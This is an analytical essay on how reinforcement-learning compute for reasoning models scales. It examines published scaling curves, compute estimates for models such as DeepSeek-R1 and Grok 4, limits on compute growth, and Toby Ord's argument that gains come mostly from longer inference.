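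The same formula fit the results when Khatri and colleagues trained on mathematics and programming together, but the curve was steeper for mathematics (B = 2.05) than for code (B = 1.09). Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain would take about 9 times as much compute in mathematics and 56 times as much in code, so progress in code was more gradual and continued for longer. The ceilings were almost the same, at 0.595 for mathematics and 0.615 for code.

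### The companies' log-linear curves

The leading developers train larger models for longer than academic groups can afford, but publish much less about the results. All the figures below come from the developers, and no outside group has reproduced the curves.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems both grew log-linearly with RL compute, measured in training steps. Some of that growth could come from memorizing the problems, so a second chart shows results on problems the model had not trained on. Meta describes the improvement there as smooth and predictable, though the text gives no scores or slopes. According to Fortune (2026), Meta calls Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder", on which each generation of models validates the last before the company goes further. If Meta follows that plan, its later models will test whether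 the improvement remains predictable.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes RL on a model that had seen no written-out reasoning beforehand. The model has a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft trained separate versions for science and mathematics, for programming with tools, and for helpfulness and safety, then combined them. In the science and mathematics run, which was the longest, scores on the 2025 AIME and on a hard set of programming problems rose log-linearly over thousands of steps. The programming version's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, also kept rising.

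Early in the science and mathematics run, small numerical mismatches between the program that wrote answers and the one that updated the model sometimes built up until performance collapsed, much like the precision problem in the ScaleRL study. Going back to a copy saved before the collapse often failed because the fault was already in the model's parameters. Microsoft AI instead used *self-distillation*. It collected about a million successful reasoning texts that the model had written during RL, used them for supervised fine-tuning of a fresh copy of the model from before RL, and resumed RL from there. The fresh copy roughly matched the old model's performance without its instability. Texts from very early in the run set the model back, while using only texts from the very end left it with less room to improve.

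Self-distillation also let Microsoft switch to a better base model partway through without losing what the old one had learned from RL. The published curve covers several versions of the base model. Over the same run, Microsoft raised the maximum answer length from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 in four doublings, and improved its algorithms and software. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a larger model and longer answers both raised the ceiling, so Microsoft's straight line is probably made up of several curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last. The line is good evidence that a well-run development programme can sustain progress for thousands of steps, but it doesn't show how far RL compute would have taken the first base model.

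Counting steps also makes the gains from compute look larger than they are. Later steps usually use more compute because the model writes longer answers. Suppose a score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in steps, but the average compute per step quadruples over the same stretch. Total compute has then grown fortyfold, and the gain per tenfold increase in compute is only about 6 points. Microsoft AI also had the model try each problem 16 times before deciding whether to use it, and discarded problems that were too easy or too hard for it. The attempts at discarded problems used compute but aren't included in the step count. Meta's steps are hard to convert to compute because it penalized long reasoning, and on some tests the answers grew longer, then much shorter, then longer again.

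Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes the broadest claim, in Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. (By "the end", he means that AI is close to matching the best human experts, not that returns are falling.) Amodei pointed out that other companies had published log-linear results for mathematics contests, and said Anthropic saw the same pattern on "a wide variety of RL tasks". He expects wider training to produce more general skills, as happened in pretraining between GPT-1, which learned mostly from fiction, and GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the web.

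If Amodei is right about the range of tasks, that matters more than another AIME curve, because a contest soon stops being informative as models approach its maximum score. MAI-Thinking-1, for example, finished at 97% on the 2025 AIME. But Amodei named no tasks beyond mathematics contests and gave no slopes. Patel had just said that there was no publicly known scaling law for RL. That was slightly too strong after ScaleRL, but it still fairly described what the leading developers had disclosed.

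The three companies are unlikely to all be wrong about log-linear growth, since they work so differently and academic runs show the same pattern in their middle stretch. However, companies choose which curves to publish and have little reason to show one that flattened. Even if growth is log-linear, the slope may be too shallow to justify the cost of more compute. Ord bases his case that RL is inefficient on the slopes of such lines.

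### Larger models learn faster, up to a point

If progress depends on moving to better base models, it matters how the return on RL changes with model size. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* by applying GRPO to seven Qwen2.5 models, which share a design but range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 500 others.

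They tracked the error rate L, the share of test problems that a model got wrong, and found that

log L = −k(N) log C + E(N)

where N is the number of parameters, C is compute and E(N) sets the starting level. The important quantity is k(N), which they call learning efficiency. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error rate by 10^(−k). With k = 0.1, a value within the range they plotted, the factor is 0.79. A model that began with 60% of its answers wrong would have 48% wrong after a tenfold increase in compute, 38% after a hundredfold increase and 30% after a thousandfold increase. The gains are 12, 10 and 8 points, so returns diminish, but gently.

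Learning efficiency rose with model size according to

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

where Kmax is the limit for very large models and N0 is the size at which a model reaches half of that limit. If N0 were 10 billion parameters, for example, a 10-billion-parameter model would have 50% of the maximum efficiency, a 30-billion-parameter model 75% and a 90-billion-parameter model 90%. In the experiments, the improvement slowed noticeably above 32 billion parameters. For a while, the 32-billion-parameter model was even ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one at equal compute, because each step cost less and it could take more of them.

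In reasoning training, larger models started out performing better, learned faster and finished with fewer errors. This is more encouraging than what Hou and colleagues found for RLHF, where larger models gained less from training with the same reward model. Only the speed of learning levels off as models grow, so a larger model would keep its better starting point even if k(N) stopped rising altogether.

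The evidence for the levelling-off is limited and depends heavily on the two largest models. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the trend beyond 72 billion parameters or in mixture-of-experts models, the design that Microsoft used. They did repeat the experiment on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The formula fitted these about as well as it fitted the Qwen models, although the largest Llama model solved only about 50% of the test problems, against 59% for the largest Qwen model.

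Their formula also has no ceiling below 100%, so with enough compute the error rate would approach zero. The formula explained over 99% of the variation in their results, but that doesn't rule out a ceiling like ScaleRL's. A power law can fit the rising part of a curve very well and still be wrong about where the curve ends, as Khatri and colleagues found when theirs predicted a perfect score. The Qwen models also wrote short answers, averaging roughly 700 to 1,400 tokens according to a chart in the paper's 2025 version, while ScaleRL's standard setting allowed about 12,000 tokens for reasoning alone. The Qwen runs most likely ended before a ceiling became visible.

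Tan and colleagues could reuse each problem up to 25 times without noticeably hurting performance, as long as the total amount of training stayed the same. At 100 repetitions, the model began to overfit, meaning that it learned the training problems at the expense of new ones. A shortage of problems therefore would not necessarily slow the gains from more compute right away.

Second, training on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests but barely improved them in programming and science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Microsoft AI, however, found that science and mathematics problems in the training mix improved its model's programming and use of tools. Its training was far broader and longer, which may explain the difference. Either way, improvement in one subject doesn't guarantee improvement in another.

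### How far ahead the curves can predict

For a single stable run past its midpoint, the published tests support predictions of performance at up to two or three times the compute already spent. Cheng and colleagues likewise found extrapolation reliable to about twice the compute. That range is useful to a developer deciding whether to continue a run, but it is small compared with the increases in compute that companies make between models. The tenfold increase from o1 to o3 was well outside the range anyone has tested publicly.

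Early results are more useful for choosing between methods. Khatri and colleagues identified methods with high ceilings from runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours, about a sixth of the compute used in their longest run, and then applied what they had learned at the larger scale. Choosing this way still requires fitting a curve to the early results, because a method that is ahead early may level off first.

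The evidence on model size is a prediction from models of up to 32 billion parameters to one of 72 billion, a little over twice the size. No published formula predicts the effect of replacing the base model, the training problems and the method together, which is the change that matters most in the long run. Khatri and colleagues list a law connecting pretraining, model size and RL data as future work. Experiments on chess have begun to link pretraining to the gains from RL, but they are far from providing a forecast for a commercial model.

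This makes both sides' cases weaker than their charts suggest. Sceptics can point out that as scores approach ceilings of 0.61 to 0.71, more compute adds almost nothing. In the largest 8-billion-parameter run, B was 1.7, so each further tenfold increase in compute would remove about 98% of the remaining gap to the ceiling. But those ceilings belonged to particular models and settings, and moving from the small model to Scout raised the ceiling by more than the last 50,000 GPU-hours of training raised the score. Optimists can point to unbroken lines over thousands of steps, but at least one of those lines depended on new base models and longer answers along the way.

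The ScaleRL formula also predicts scores only on problems much like those in training, rather than the abilities people care about. Performance on a separate test, the 2024 AIME, generally rose along with those scores, but in runs with small batches it stopped improving early while the scores kept rising.

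## How much longer can the compute for reasoning training keep growing?

The compute for reasoning training can probably keep growing for a few more years, but by a factor of three or four a year, far slower than the early pace of tenfold every few months. Developers could grow it that fast because they used so little compute for this stage that they could multiply it without needing many more chips. The few companies that have disclosed anything about this compute have used up most of that room for fast growth. Training tasks are also getting longer, so the same compute allows fewer attempts.

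### The forecast that growth would slow

In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI forecast that RL compute could not keep growing tenfold every four months, its pace from o1 to o3, while the total compute in the largest training runs grew only about fourfold a year. He expected the two rates to converge, perhaps by 2026, and thought progress in reasoning models might then slow.

Growing tenfold every four months means three tenfold increases a year, while growing fourfold a year means only 0.6 of one, because log₁₀ 4 ≈ 0.6. If each tenfold increase brings the same gain, slowing from the first rate to the second would cut the yearly gain from compute to a fifth of what it was.

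The same numbers give a rough date for when RL compute catches up with the largest training runs. With RL compute growing 1,000-fold a year and the largest runs growing about fourfold, the gap shrinks about 250-fold a year. A hundredfold gap closes in 10 months and a thousandfold gap in 15, so a tenfold error in the starting point moves the date by only five months. The assumed growth rate matters much more. If RL compute had grown tenfold a year, a hundredfold gap would have taken five years to close.

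Josh You estimated that rate from only one pair of models. The tenfold figure comes from a chart that OpenAI showed in a livestream about o3, without explaining what the horizontal axis measured. He took it to be RL compute alone. The chart shows an early version of o1 scoring about 25% on the AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with that little total training compute could hardly have scored so high.

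### How much compute the first reasoning models used

You's estimate of the starting point relied on a few public figures. DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as o1, and Epoch AI had estimated that its RL took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or around $1 million of computing. RL for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took about 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the pretraining compute of the model it came from. RL for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took less than 10^20 FLOP. The Nvidia and Microsoft figures are poor guides to the compute needed to advance the frontier, because both companies had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning generated by other companies' models. The largest training runs of any kind had passed 10^26 FLOP, more than a hundred times the estimate for R1.

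You also cited a January 2025 essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on RL. Amodei said that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions. You estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars would pay for more than 10^26 FLOP, so the increase Amodei described would have brought RL up to the size of the largest existing training runs.

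Greenblatt, also writing in May 2025, guessed that o3's RL had taken about as much GPU time as GPT-4's pretraining. If so, companies could use about 30 times more compute for RL with the chips they already had, but growth at the o1-to-o3 rate would reach that limit in six months. He thought a shortage of training environments was holding RL back more than a shortage of chips.

The estimate for R1 turned out to be much too high. Ege Erdil had derived it in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* by multiplying the number of training steps, questions per step, answers per question, tokens per answer, active parameters, and FLOP per parameter and token:

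8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

Pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so by Erdil's estimate RL used about 20% as much. He took his figures of 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers per question from DeepSeek's earlier work, and called them the biggest uncertainty in his calculation. R1-Zero used 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, which makes about 5.3 million answers in total instead of Erdil's 524 million. With those numbers and the actual 10,400 steps, the same formula gives 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2% of pretraining. That is probably too low, since R1-Zero's answers became much longer towards the end.

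Khatri and colleagues give a third figure, 3.75%, based on chip time. They divided roughly 100,000 GPU-hours of RL by the 2.66 million GPU-hours of pretraining. DeepSeek's own figures, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), support this. R1-Zero trained on 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. At the chips' full 16-bit speed, that time would allow at most 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and no real run comes close to full speed.

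RL uses chips particularly inefficiently because it spends so much time generating text. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that RL reaches 5–20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. On that assumption, R1-Zero used between 2 × 10^22 and 7 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 0.6% to 2.4% of the FLOP used for pretraining. The share of chip time is still more useful than the share of FLOP for judging how far RL can grow, because developers have to buy chip time.

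If o1 resembled R1, the lower figure would give RL another five to eight months of rapid growth. In You's view, though, o1 was probably the larger model, because it cost much more to run.

### Catching up with pretraining

When RL is a small part of training compute, increasing it tenfold adds very little to the total. In the table, a hypothetical developer multiplies RL compute by ten and leaves pretraining unchanged.

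| RL compute before the increase, relative to pretraining | Growth in total training compute | Time needed if the total grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times | 3 weeks |
| 10% | 1.8 times | 5 months |
| 100% | 5.5 times | 15 months |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times | 19 months |

Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, moving compute from pretraining to RL doesn't help much. A developer that gave up pretraining altogether would only double its RL compute, the same gain as six months of growth at fourfold per year.

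xAI claimed to have reached this point in July 2025. In its announcement of Grok 4, xAI said that it had run RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, helped by a sixfold improvement in efficiency. At the launch, it showed a chart in which Grok 4 had the same pretraining compute as Grok 3 and about as much RL compute again. The chart had no numbers, so nobody outside the company can convert it to FLOP. If "scale" meant GPU time, RL's share of the FLOP was probably smaller, because of its lower efficiency.

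Another claim from the launch is hard to reconcile with the chart. According to R&D World, Elon Musk said that xAI had increased training tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4. But adding as much RL compute as pretraining compute would only double the total. A tenfold increase would require about nine times as much RL as pretraining. Musk's figure makes more sense as the growth in RL compute alone, which is how Khatri and colleagues describe the step from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

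xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba added that Grok 4 had used ten times as much RL compute as any rival. If so, the other companies still had about one cheap tenfold increase left in mid-2025. Ba was presumably guessing, because his rivals don't publish their totals.

In 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, disclosed that it had scaled up RL 20-fold for its model Composer 1.5 and used more compute for RL than for pretraining the base model. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports this disclosure and concludes that the leading AI companies now also use more compute for RL than for pretraining. Cursor's ratio can't support that conclusion, because RL overtakes pretraining sooner when the base model took less compute to pretrain.

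The evidence about OpenAI is indirect. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that all the gains over 18 months came from later stages of training. But Greenblatt thought o3 probably started from the newer GPT-4.1. If SemiAnalysis is right, OpenAI pretrained only once and could put most of its additional training compute into RL, so RL's share of the total would have risen with each model.

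Developers have reason to stop shifting compute towards RL once it no longer brings a better return than pretraining. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, made this point in a post quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*. Pretraining wasn't dead, he wrote, "it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up". Once reasoning had caught up, a developer would expand both stages, and compute for neither could grow faster than total training compute for long.

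You's forecast for compute therefore looks roughly right, although the evidence is mostly company claims that outsiders can't check. Even if the forecast is right, progress may not have slowed as well.

### The cost of longer tasks

The number of attempts may grow much more slowly than compute, because each attempt is getting longer. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) gives some figures. R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem when DeepSeek released it and about 23,000 after an update in May 2025. METR let o3 use around 16 million tokens, including what it read, on each of its much longer software tasks. Ord guesses that o3 needed to write about a million tokens for the tasks it completed half the time, which take people about an hour and a half.

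Under Erdil's formula, a model with R1's 37 billion active parameters uses about 3 × 10^15 FLOP for a 10,000-token attempt and a hundred times that for a million-token attempt. A training run of 10^24 FLOP could cover 340 million of the short attempts or 3.4 million of the long ones. A developer would need a hundred times as much compute to make 340 million long attempts, which would take 3.3 years to reach if compute grew fourfold a year.

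The difference is even larger than this suggests, because the model has to take all the earlier tokens into account when it generates each new one. Erdil estimates that in R1's design, this work already takes as much compute as everything else combined at around 5,000 tokens, and it keeps growing with length.

Longer tasks could absorb most of the growth in compute. Ord cites METR's original estimate that time horizons double every seven months. If developers trained on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, and tokens per attempt rose in proportion to task length, the compute needed per attempt would grow 3.3-fold a year. With total compute growing fourfold a year, developers could then run only about 20% more attempts annually. If time horizons doubled every four months, compute per attempt would grow eightfold a year and the number of attempts would halve annually. The assumptions about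 task choice and token use are pessimistic, since much of the training can use shorter tasks and models can learn to work more concisely.

Long attempts also take time that adding chips can't reduce, because a model writes its tokens one after another. DeepSeek served R1 at around 50 tokens a second, and at that speed a million tokens take five and a half hours. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in each round of R1-Zero's training, the model generated 8,192 answers and then took 16 training steps on them. The run had 650 of these rounds and took just over eight days. With million-token attempts, generation alone would take 150 days. Developers can shorten that time by generating tokens faster, or by updating the model while attempts are still in progress, as Khatri and colleagues did.

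### How much a model can learn from a grade

Ord's main argument is about information, which he measures in *bits*. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, because its prediction can be checked against the text. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining.

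In reasoning training, a model may write 10,000 tokens and then get a single pass-or-fail grade, which carries at most one bit of information. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. With a million tokens per attempt, it is 3 million times less.

The grade carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the average information in a grade is

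H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A grade that is almost always the same carries little information. In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Groups of 16 with both passes and failures | Average number of attempts per such group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | over 99.9% | 16 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 81% | 20 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 15% | 108 |
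| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1.6% | about 1,000 |

At a 1% success rate and a million tokens per attempt, the model would write 108 million tokens for each group it could learn from. The same problem arises at high success rates. Many practical uses require a model to be more than 99% reliable, and to reach that level a developer must train it on tasks where it rarely fails. At a 99% success rate, a grade carries 0.08 bits and only 15% of groups are useful, the same as at a 1% rate.

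Reasoning training is more effective than these numbers alone would indicate, because some bits are far more useful than others. R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million grades for correctness, which at one bit each is at most 0.7 megabytes of information, yet its AIME score rose fivefold. By Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens had supplied up to 5.5 terabytes. Ord accepts that bits differ in usefulness. A grade nearly always bears on the task at hand, while much of the information in web text, such as the exact wording of a hastily written comment, is of little use to anyone. He also notes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, which may differ greatly from what it does learn.

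RL's compute disadvantage relative to pretraining makes returns diminish faster only if it grows during training. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to teach the same thing, each tenfold increase in compute would still add as many points as the last. Longer answers make the disadvantage grow, and R1-Zero's answers lengthened fairly steadily for most of its run. If length rises in proportion to the number of steps, total compute rises with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. Where progress depends on the number of steps, this halves the gain from each tenfold increase in compute.

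That handicap is real, but much smaller than a factor of a million. Ord separately estimates that RL needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute, which implies a bigger handicap, though Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on RL scaling thin.

Developers can also get more information from each attempt, most simply by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty and replacing them as the model improves. At a 50% success rate, nearly every group of attempts at a task is useful, almost seven times the share at a 1% success rate. Khatri and colleagues excluded groups with identical scores from their updates. This keeps those groups from diluting the training signal, but the developer has already used compute to generate the answers. Developers therefore need to predict which tasks the model will sometimes solve, which gets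 harder when a single attempt takes hours.

Partial credit is another option. If a program is scored by how many of ten tests it passes, and all eleven scores are equally likely, the score carries about 3.5 bits instead of one. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits this way, even from a very finely graded score. A few bits would be a severalfold improvement, but they wouldn't offset a hundredfold increase in the length of attempts.

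*Distillation*, in which one model trains on text written by another, avoids the problem of sparse grades because the model learns from every token. DeepSeek used it as part of R1's own training, fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning texts from an earlier version that had been through RL. Erdil estimates that these examples total about 6.4 billion tokens, which is negligible next to the 14.8 trillion used in pretraining. Some model has to discover the reasoning first, so distillation doesn't reduce the compute needed to find new abilities, but it lets developers transfer them to new models without repeating all the RL.

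Ord attributes the success of RL so far to its focus. He thinks it can teach a narrow skill deeply despite the sparse feedback, as it did in DeepMind's programs for Go and Atari games, but will produce fewer unplanned abilities than pretraining did. This is a hypothesis, and he offers no measurements for current language models. If he's right, companies will have to divide their RL compute among all the fields in which they want their models to improve.

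### Experiments, chips and power

Developers use only part of their research compute for the final training run. Josh You warned that companies might need many parallel experiments to find out which problems, reward models and methods work. DeepSeek reported a total of 147,000 GPU-hours for R1, or $294,000 at rental prices, but this leaves out the preparatory experiments on a smaller model. Khatri and colleagues used less than a quarter of their GPU-hours on their largest run, though they were studying methods, so a high proportion of experiments is expected.

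If experiments always take three-quarters of the compute, the final run is a quarter of the size it could have been, which puts it a year behind at fourfold annual growth, but it still grows as fast as total compute. It would grow more slowly if experiments' share kept rising, for example because longer tasks made every experiment use more compute.

The supply of computing may also grow more slowly than You assumed. Greenblatt expected the compute used in the largest training runs to grow about 3.5-fold a year, which he calculated by multiplying growth in spending (about 2.6-fold a year) by improvement in computing per dollar (about 1.35-fold). Compute had grown faster in the past partly because training runs got longer, and he doubted that companies would keep extending them while methods were improving so quickly.

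He expected a further slowdown by around 2029, when either investors or chip factories would reach their limits. In 2025, he estimated that AI chips took up about 15% of the relevant factory capacity. That leaves room for fewer than three doublings before further growth requires new factories.

For a while, the leading AI companies could instead use a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 16 million Nvidia H100s, most of it outside those companies. But doubling their share would sustain fourfold annual growth for only six months, and they also need chips to serve their customers.

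Electricity is another constraint. xAI used a cluster of 200,000 GPUs for Grok 4. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so that many H100s would need about 140 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. If computing power grew fourfold a year and chips became no more efficient, a cluster would need 2.2 gigawatts after two years and 9 gigawatts after three, as much as several large nuclear power stations produce. Newer chips do more computation per watt, which delays the problem.

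The growth rates compare as follows, assuming that RL keeps a constant share of compute after the initial catch-up:

| Growth in RL compute | Tenfold increases per year | Time for one tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every four months (o1 to o3) | 3.0 | 4 months |
| Fourfold a year (You's estimate for all training) | 0.60 | 20 months |
| 3.5-fold a year (Greenblatt's estimate) | 0.54 | 22 months |
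| 1.35-fold a year (constant spending, better chips) | 0.13 | almost 8 years |

The difference between You's and Greenblatt's estimates matters little compared with whether spending keeps growing. If it stopped growing, better chips alone would take almost eight years to provide the increase in compute that OpenAI made between o1 and o3. Greenblatt thought progress might not slow until two or three years after growth in compute did. More efficient training would also help. If the sixfold improvement that xAI claimed for Grok 4 was real and other companies can match it, it would equal 15 months of compute growing fourfold a year.

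## Does reasoning training make models more capable, or only let them think longer?

Reasoning training makes models more capable and also lets them think longer, but longer thinking accounts for most of the measured gain in at least one early reasoning model. After the training, a model scores somewhat higher even when its answers are no longer than before. It can also make good use of answers many times longer, which has raised its scores more. Toby Ord concludes that further progress will depend mainly on paying for more tokens at every use, because more RL will soon cost too much. His account of the early models is fairly well supported, but his estimates of how much RL is needed for future gains are much less reliable. The price of any given level of performance is also falling fast.

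The split matters because a developer pays for training once but pays for inference compute with every answer. If a gain requires thirty times as many tokens, each answer costs roughly thirty times as much, and the total bill grows as more customers use the model.

### The first reasoning models

Outsiders rarely know which model a commercial reasoning model was built from. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* uses Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, and assumes that it was built from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI had already run both models on several benchmarks and recorded how many tokens each produced.

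Sonnet 3.7 can spend more or fewer tokens on a problem, and its scores rose log-linearly with the number of tokens. Ord extended this line back to the number of tokens the older model had used. The gap between the line and the older model's score at that point is the gain at equal length. The rest of the improvement came from writing answers up to 30 times as long.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
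|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (high-school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of the AIME) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The older model's AIME score was close to 0%, where a straight line fits poorly, but Ord found that the gain at equal length was still much smaller than the gain from longer answers when he used S-shaped curves. If Sonnet 3.7 started from a better model than he assumed, then part of the gain at equal length came from that model, and RL contributed even less.

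Epoch AI had drawn a different conclusion from the same data. Its central estimate was that matching the improvement through pretraining alone would have taken about ten times as much pretraining compute, with a range from one to a hundred times. It attributed roughly half of the improvement to training and half to longer thinking. But it attributed everything Sonnet 3.7 gained with extended thinking off to training, even though the model still wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Ord's method counts the effect of those extra tokens as longer thinking, which is more accurate.

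Neither split shows what longer answers would have achieved without the training. If the older model would have gained nothing on MATH from writing thirty times as much, the split depends on which change is added first. Adding the training first credits 6 points to training and 28 to length, as in the table, while adding the length first credits all 34 to training. Both calculations are correct, because 28 of the points require both training and length. Ord himself says that RL "unlocked" the longer reasoning. The table is best read as showing how much of the improvement a user loses by refusing to pay for long answers.

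### Two slopes from OpenAI's charts

The Sonnet comparison covers only the first step, from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates the effect of further RL using the two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots AIME scores against RL compute and the other against inference compute, each over about a hundredfold increase.

Over that range, inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. Ord treats the second slope as half the first. RL then needs twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same gain, so multiplying inference compute by x is worth multiplying RL compute by x²:

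- 3 times the inference compute ≈ 10 times the RL compute
- 100 times the inference compute ≈ 10,000 times the RL compute

He used a third chart, from OpenAI's launch of o3, as a check. It shows o1 over three tenfold increases in RL compute and o3 over one more. Over all four, scores on another version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase, which is close to the slope for o1.

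The figure of 10,000 is approximate. A gain of 60 points takes 60/16.5 ≈ 3.6 tenfold increases in compute at the o1 slope, or about 4,300 times as much, and 3.9 at the o3 slope, or about 7,400 times. Small errors in reading the scores also change the result a lot, because they change an exponent. If the true o1 scores were 30% and 69%, the multiple would be about 1,200, and if they were 36% and 63%, it would be about 28,000. RL has the shallower slope in all these cases, so that finding is more reliable than the 10,000 figure.

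Epoch AI objected in February 2026 that Ord was reading slopes from a handful of points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. Ord has a partial answer for o1, because OpenAI also released a version of that chart with *relative* compute marked, which confirms the hundredfold range, but he has no answer for the o3 chart, whose horizontal axis OpenAI never explained. The evidence also comes from only one company and one mathematics contest. Ord argues that other companies can't be getting much better returns, because their models are about as good as OpenAI's, but this follows only if they also used about as much RL compute, which nobody outside those companies knows.

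The RL chart also doesn't hold answer length fixed. If o1's answers grew during training, as R1-Zero's did, some of its 33-point rise came from longer thinking too.

Comparing models at equal length avoids this problem. According to OpenAI's charts, o3 matched o1's scores with about a third as many tokens. This fits Ord's rule, since o3 had about ten times o1's RL compute. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third as many tokens on the software test SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond. Ord says he would expect this if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5's RL compute, so the second comparison can't confirm the rule. The models may also differ in their pretraining, data and methods. Ord had warned in his Sonnet analysis that comparing released models would count gains from other sources as gains from RL.

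Two threefold savings in a row, whatever their cause, are good evidence that these models became more capable at a fixed length. But the improvement wasn't uniform. Ord notes in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that o1 did better than o3 or GPT-5 on METR's software tasks when all three had small token budgets.

A better training method can also change the slope. In the ScaleRL study, which Epoch AI cited, an improved method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO did on comparable benchmarks. If the slope in Ord's estimate doubled, matching 100 times the inference compute would take 100 times the RL compute instead of 10,000 times. Epoch AI acknowledged that the study used far less compute than o1 or o3 and isn't directly comparable. Epoch AI also thought that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part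 of training costs, and that better and more varied tasks had probably steepened the slope since then. This is plausible, but no company has published the curve needed to check it.

### When more RL stops being a bargain

Suppose that pretraining a model takes 100 units of compute and that serving it to customers over its lifetime takes another 100. Under Ord's rule, the developer can get the same gain from ten times the RL compute or three times the tokens per answer.

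| Cost of RL so far | Additional cost of ten times the RL | Additional cost of three times the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 200 |
| 10 | 90 | 200 |
| 100 | 900 | 200 |

The first row resembles Ord's account of the step from o1 to o3, when gains from RL were cheap. In the last row, RL already costs as much as pretraining, as xAI said it did for Grok 4, and longer answers are much cheaper than more RL. In November 2025, Ord expected that scaling RL by 10 or 100 times would bring perhaps "another jump or two" beyond GPT-5, after which gains would no longer be cheap.

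But the crossover depends on how much people use the model. In the example, the two options cost the same when RL has already cost about 22 units. If serving the model cost 1,000 units instead of 100, tripling the tokens would add 2,000, and more RL would remain the cheaper choice until RL had cost about 222 units. Ord says the leading companies already spend more on serving their models than on training them, which gives them a reason to keep scaling up RL for longer than the table suggests, though they would still need the chips to do it.

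### From 10,000-fold to a million-fold

Ord's most pessimistic number is his estimate of how much additional RL would bring a much larger improvement, similar to the step from one GPT generation to the next. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 100 times more pretraining compute than the model before. He calls his estimate an educated guess.

In a 2021 study, Andy Jones estimated that using 100 times the training compute improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times the inference compute. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson reached the same estimate in a 2023 analysis. By Ord's rule, achieving that gain through RL would take 1,000² times the RL compute, or a million times.

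He calculates that an increase of that size for Grok 4 would mean replacing each GPU in xAI's data centre with five new data centres, and using five years of the world's electricity to run them. Epoch AI estimates that training compute overall grows fourfold a year. If RL compute grew at that rate, a million-fold increase would take ten years, assuming money and power didn't run out.

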